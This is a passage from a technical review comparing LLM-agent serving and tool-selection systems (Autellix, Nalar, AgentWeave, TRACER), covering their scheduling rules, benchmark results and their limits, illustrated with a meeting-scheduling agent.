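where tₖ is the time the model spent on the agent's kth call. The call with the lowest value goes first, so a new agent goes ahead of one that has already used a lot of model time. For agents that make parallel calls, Autellix uses the longest chain of dependent calls so far. To keep long-running agents from waiting forever, it moves a call to the front if the agent's waiting time grows too large relative to its running time.

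Luo and colleagues illustrate the rule with four programs that arrive together at a server that can run two calls at a time. Program A needs calls of 4, 3, 1 and 1 time units, B needs 3, 3 and 4, C needs 1 and 2, and D needs one call of 4. The last row of the table, added to their example, shows the best possible result if every call's length were known in advance.

| Rule | Total waiting time | Average finishing time |
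|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 18 | 11.0 |
| Interrupt long calls, but treat each new call as a new job | 18 | 11.0 |
| Autellix | 12 | 9.5 |
| All lengths known | 7 | 8.25 |

The second rule brings no improvement because A and B return to the front of the queue with every new call. Autellix avoids this and so achieves a little over half of the improvement that full knowledge would bring.

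The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Falcon 180B, which are all now old. The workloads were chatbot conversations, ReAct agents from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, a tree-search agent called LATS, and a mixture of all three. On a heavily loaded server, the ReAct agents spent 87% of their time in the engine waiting for their turn.

The table shows the most programs Autellix could serve at the same latency, as a multiple of the number served by each system it was compared with. The cache for repeated text was off in the plain version of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and on in the optimized version.

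| Workload | Average calls per program | Against plain vLLM | Against optimized vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and ReAct | 6.7 and 10.8 | 8× | 2× |
| Tree search | 159.7 | 5× | 2× |
| Mixture | | 15× | 5× |

The paper's headline gain of 4 to 15 times is over plain vLLM, so it includes the benefit of an existing feature that the baseline wasn't using. The comparison with optimized vLLM is fairer. The gain was largest on the mixture, where a program that had already run for a long time was probably a tree search with many more calls to make.

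### Nalar: priority from progress

*NALAR* (Agarwal, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the opposite rule, giving priority to the request that has completed the most calls. Suppose run B's first update has just failed, and run B and a new run both need the model at the same moment. Autellix would serve the new run first, while NALAR would serve run B first.

Whether a scheduler should favor new runs or runs that have already made many calls depends on how run lengths vary. If half of all runs need 5 calls and half need 50, a run that continues past its fifth call has 45 left, while a new one has 27.5 left on average, so the new run should go first. If every run needs 20 calls, a run that has completed 18 should go before a new one because it has only 2 left.

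The workload study contains signs of both situations. If a run had the same chance of ending after every turn, its past turns wouldn't help predict how many remained, and the standard deviation of run length would be close to the mean. In Gemma's runs on the data-analytics benchmark, the standard deviation was 1.6 times the mean with thinking off, which suggests that long runs tend to continue. With thinking on, it was 0.85 times the mean, which weakly suggests the opposite. The better rule may therefore depend on whether thinking is on.

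Nalar also follows branches and retries as they happen. The developer writes ordinary Python, and Nalar replaces each call to an agent or tool with code that immediately returns a "future", a placeholder for a result that doesn't exist yet. Each future records which results it depends on and which steps depend on it. If a test fails and the program calls the coding agent again, that call adds another future to the dependency graph.

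When an agent is waiting for a tool, Nalar estimates the remaining time from that tool's past average. If the estimated wait is longer than the time needed to move the agent's cache out of GPU memory and back, Nalar moves it out and starts restoring it shortly before the tool is expected to finish. A tool can finish well before its average time, and the agent then has to wait for its cache. In one configuration, Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 30 seconds to fetch a web page, but a quarter of the fetches took less than 10 seconds.

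Agarwal and colleagues tested Nalar on financial analysis, on a router that sends queries to a chat or coding agent, and on software repair with repeated tests and fixes. The baselines included Autellix and the agent libraries LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. On financial analysis, Nalar reduced average latency by up to 35% and the latency of the slowest 1–5% of requests by 34–74%. It reduced average latency by factors of up to 3.38 on the router and 2.9 on software repair.

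Switching off the priority rule raised latency on software repair by 51.3%, and switching off cache management raised it by 83.2%. The priority rule therefore helps in that workflow, where a retry may be the last step a request needs. But the researchers didn't test Autellix's rule in Nalar with everything else unchanged, so the result doesn't show that Nalar's rule is better.

### AgentWeave: one order for many paths

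*AGENTWEAVE* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to recover some of the advantages of a fixed graph for agents that use several GPU-heavy models. A document-search agent, for example, may use one model to index documents, another to rank them and a third to write the answer. If each model has its own GPUs, those of the faster models often sit idle.

AgentWeave spreads every model across all the GPUs, which work together on one kind of step at a time. It splits a long request into pieces, such as groups of documents, and lets other requests enter or leave between pieces so that the long request doesn't hold up short ones.

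Because all the GPUs do the same kind of step together, AgentWeave needs a common order of steps for requests that take different paths. It records the paths of sampled requests, aligns the parts they share, and writes out their branches and loop repetitions as one sequence. Each sampled path must be a subsequence of this sequence, so a request can skip positions but can't go backwards.

Runs A and B of the meeting task merge neatly, because run B contains all of run A's tool calls in the same order.

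| Position | Step in the merged order | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_contact | | ✓ |
| 2 | find_event | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | get_free_slots | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | update_event | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | get_free_slots | | ✓ |
| 6 | update_event | | ✓ |
| 7 | send_message | ✓ | ✓ |

Run B's retry loop has become a second pair of steps, at positions 5 and 6. After its update at position 4, run A has to wait until the schedule reaches send_message at position 7. (In practice the order would also include the model calls between the tools, and a calendar lookup needs no GPU, so AgentWeave would gain little from scheduling it.)

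### A path outside the sample

Guo and colleagues say this merging works because the types of module (models and tools) and their dependencies are known in advance. This requires less than knowing every path in advance, and the sampled paths don't include every path those modules and dependencies allow.

Suppose run D follows run A's path, but its first two updates fail. It needs get_free_slots and update_event three times each, and the merged order contains them only twice. Under the paper's rule, a request waits until the schedule reaches the module it needs. If the server repeats the order, run D can execute its third pair of steps at positions 3 and 4 and finish on the second pass; otherwise, it is stuck. The paper doesn't describe this case.

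If a schedule includes every tool and repeats, every run can finish. A schedule that cycles through the five calendar tools reaches any tool within five positions, or three on average if each tool is equally likely to come next. Any seven-call run therefore needs at most 35 positions. The sampled paths only shorten the wait. But a run that needs a tool missing from the graph can't finish.

The type of module can also be too broad to be useful. A coding agent may do nearly everything through a shell, so predicting the next module is easy but doesn't show how long it will run. In one configuration on SWE-bench Pro, Yuan and colleagues found that shell commands took 15.8 seconds on average, although a quarter finished within 0.09 seconds. AgentWeave uses running times measured beforehand to decide how to split requests, so this much variation could make its choices worse.

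### What AgentWeave's tests covered

Guo and colleagues compared AgentWeave with Autellix and with Ayo, which speeds up requests by overlapping the steps of a known graph. Four of the five workloads had workflows fixed beforehand. The table gives the factor by which AgentWeave improved each measure.

| Workload | Throughput | Average latency | 90th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of supplied documents | 1.33 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
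| Search of a stored knowledge base | 1.81 | 2.45 | 1.56 |
| Web research with a fixed workflow | 1.68 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| Image generation | 1.28 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| Web research with a dynamic workflow | 1.25 | 2.15 | 2.05 |

The last row shows the only test of merged paths. In the prototype tested, a lead agent decides how many subagents to start and whether to begin another round of research. Each subagent chooses search tools in a loop until it has enough evidence, much like a ReAct agent. But the roles and kinds of tool were fixed in advance, and the agents only did research. The tests included no coding agent with a shell, and Guo and colleagues leave more dynamic production agents and failures of external tools to future work.

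The paper also doesn't report how many runs were sampled, how many test requests left the sampled paths, or how long requests waited for the right module. The 25% gain in throughput was measured with the merged order, shared GPUs and split requests all in use, and no experiment separates their effects. The result shows that a server using a merged order can be faster on one dynamic workload, but not how good the merged order was.

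### A late step and a wrong step

If Autellix ranks an agent badly or AgentWeave's order doesn't fit a run, the agent is delayed, but it still chooses its next step from the actual result of the last one. A compiled program replaces that choice with a recorded step, so unless somebody adds a check, it can repeat run C's mistake of telling Ana the wrong time.

A delay can still change the outcome, for example if somebody else takes the 10:00 slot while the agent is waiting for the model. In Nalar's financial-analysis test, the CrewAI baseline failed at eight requests per second because its model calls timed out.

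Splitting requests, as AgentWeave does, carries a different risk because it changes what the model reads at one time. One question asked for a 1993 film in which a boy arranges for his father to meet a woman at the Empire State Building. The evidence was in two groups of documents. When the ranking step for the second group lost the result from the first, the agent answered "The Mask" instead of "Sleepless in Seattle". AgentWeave prevents this by carrying earlier results forward, but a developer has to specify which steps need them. In a check of 1,000 requests, a model judged 98.6% of the answers equivalent with and without splitting.

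### TRACER: predicting the next tool

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions more directly, to choose which tools the model sees. Descriptions of 128 tools take up a lot of the prompt, so TRACER shows the model a short list at each step.

TRACER stores the tool sequences of past successful runs in a tree, and each branch has a summary of the conversations in which agents took it. It finds the point in the tree that matches the calls made since the user's last message, then ranks the tools that came next by how often agents chose them and how closely those conversations resemble the current one. If the sequence isn't in the tree or no tool ranks clearly first, TRACER searches the tool descriptions instead.

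On a mixture of retail and telecom tasks, GPT-5.4 picked the recorded next tool 57.2% of the time when given all 128 tools and 61.9% of the time when given TRACER's list of five. The shorter list cut the input by 80%, from 14,200 tokens per step to 2,800. Some picks scored as wrong may have been fine, since most steps had only one accepted answer.

In that test, the researchers put the recorded call into the history after every step, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own choices, the share of steps outside the tree rose from 12.7% to 36.7%. TRACER then needed a list of about 30 tools to match the success rate with all tools in view (58.3% against 58.2%), though it still used 61% fewer input tokens per step. Across three sizes of tool collection, GPT-5.4 did worse with TRACER in 8 of 12 settings, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained as much as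 15.2 percentage points.

A bad prediction here can change what the agent does. Suppose the tree contains only runs A and B, and a new run follows run A until its update fails. In the tree, only send_message follows the sequence find_event, get_free_slots, update_event. Run B went back to get_free_slots after a failed update, but it began with find_contact, so it lies on another branch. TRACER would therefore offer the model only send_message, which makes run C's mistake more likely.

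A real tree would contain far more runs, but the same gap can occur wherever a retry is rare. Matching only the last two calls would fix this example, because get_free_slots followed by update_event appears in both runs. When Kher and colleagues tried this with Grok 4, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points, which is within the variation between their test splits.

They also suggest showing the model every tool whenever a run leaves the tree. They estimate that this would raise accuracy on those steps by 38 points on average and keep 84% of the token savings, but they haven't tested it in complete runs. This change wouldn't help the meeting agent, whose path is still in the tree when the tool it needs disappears from the list.
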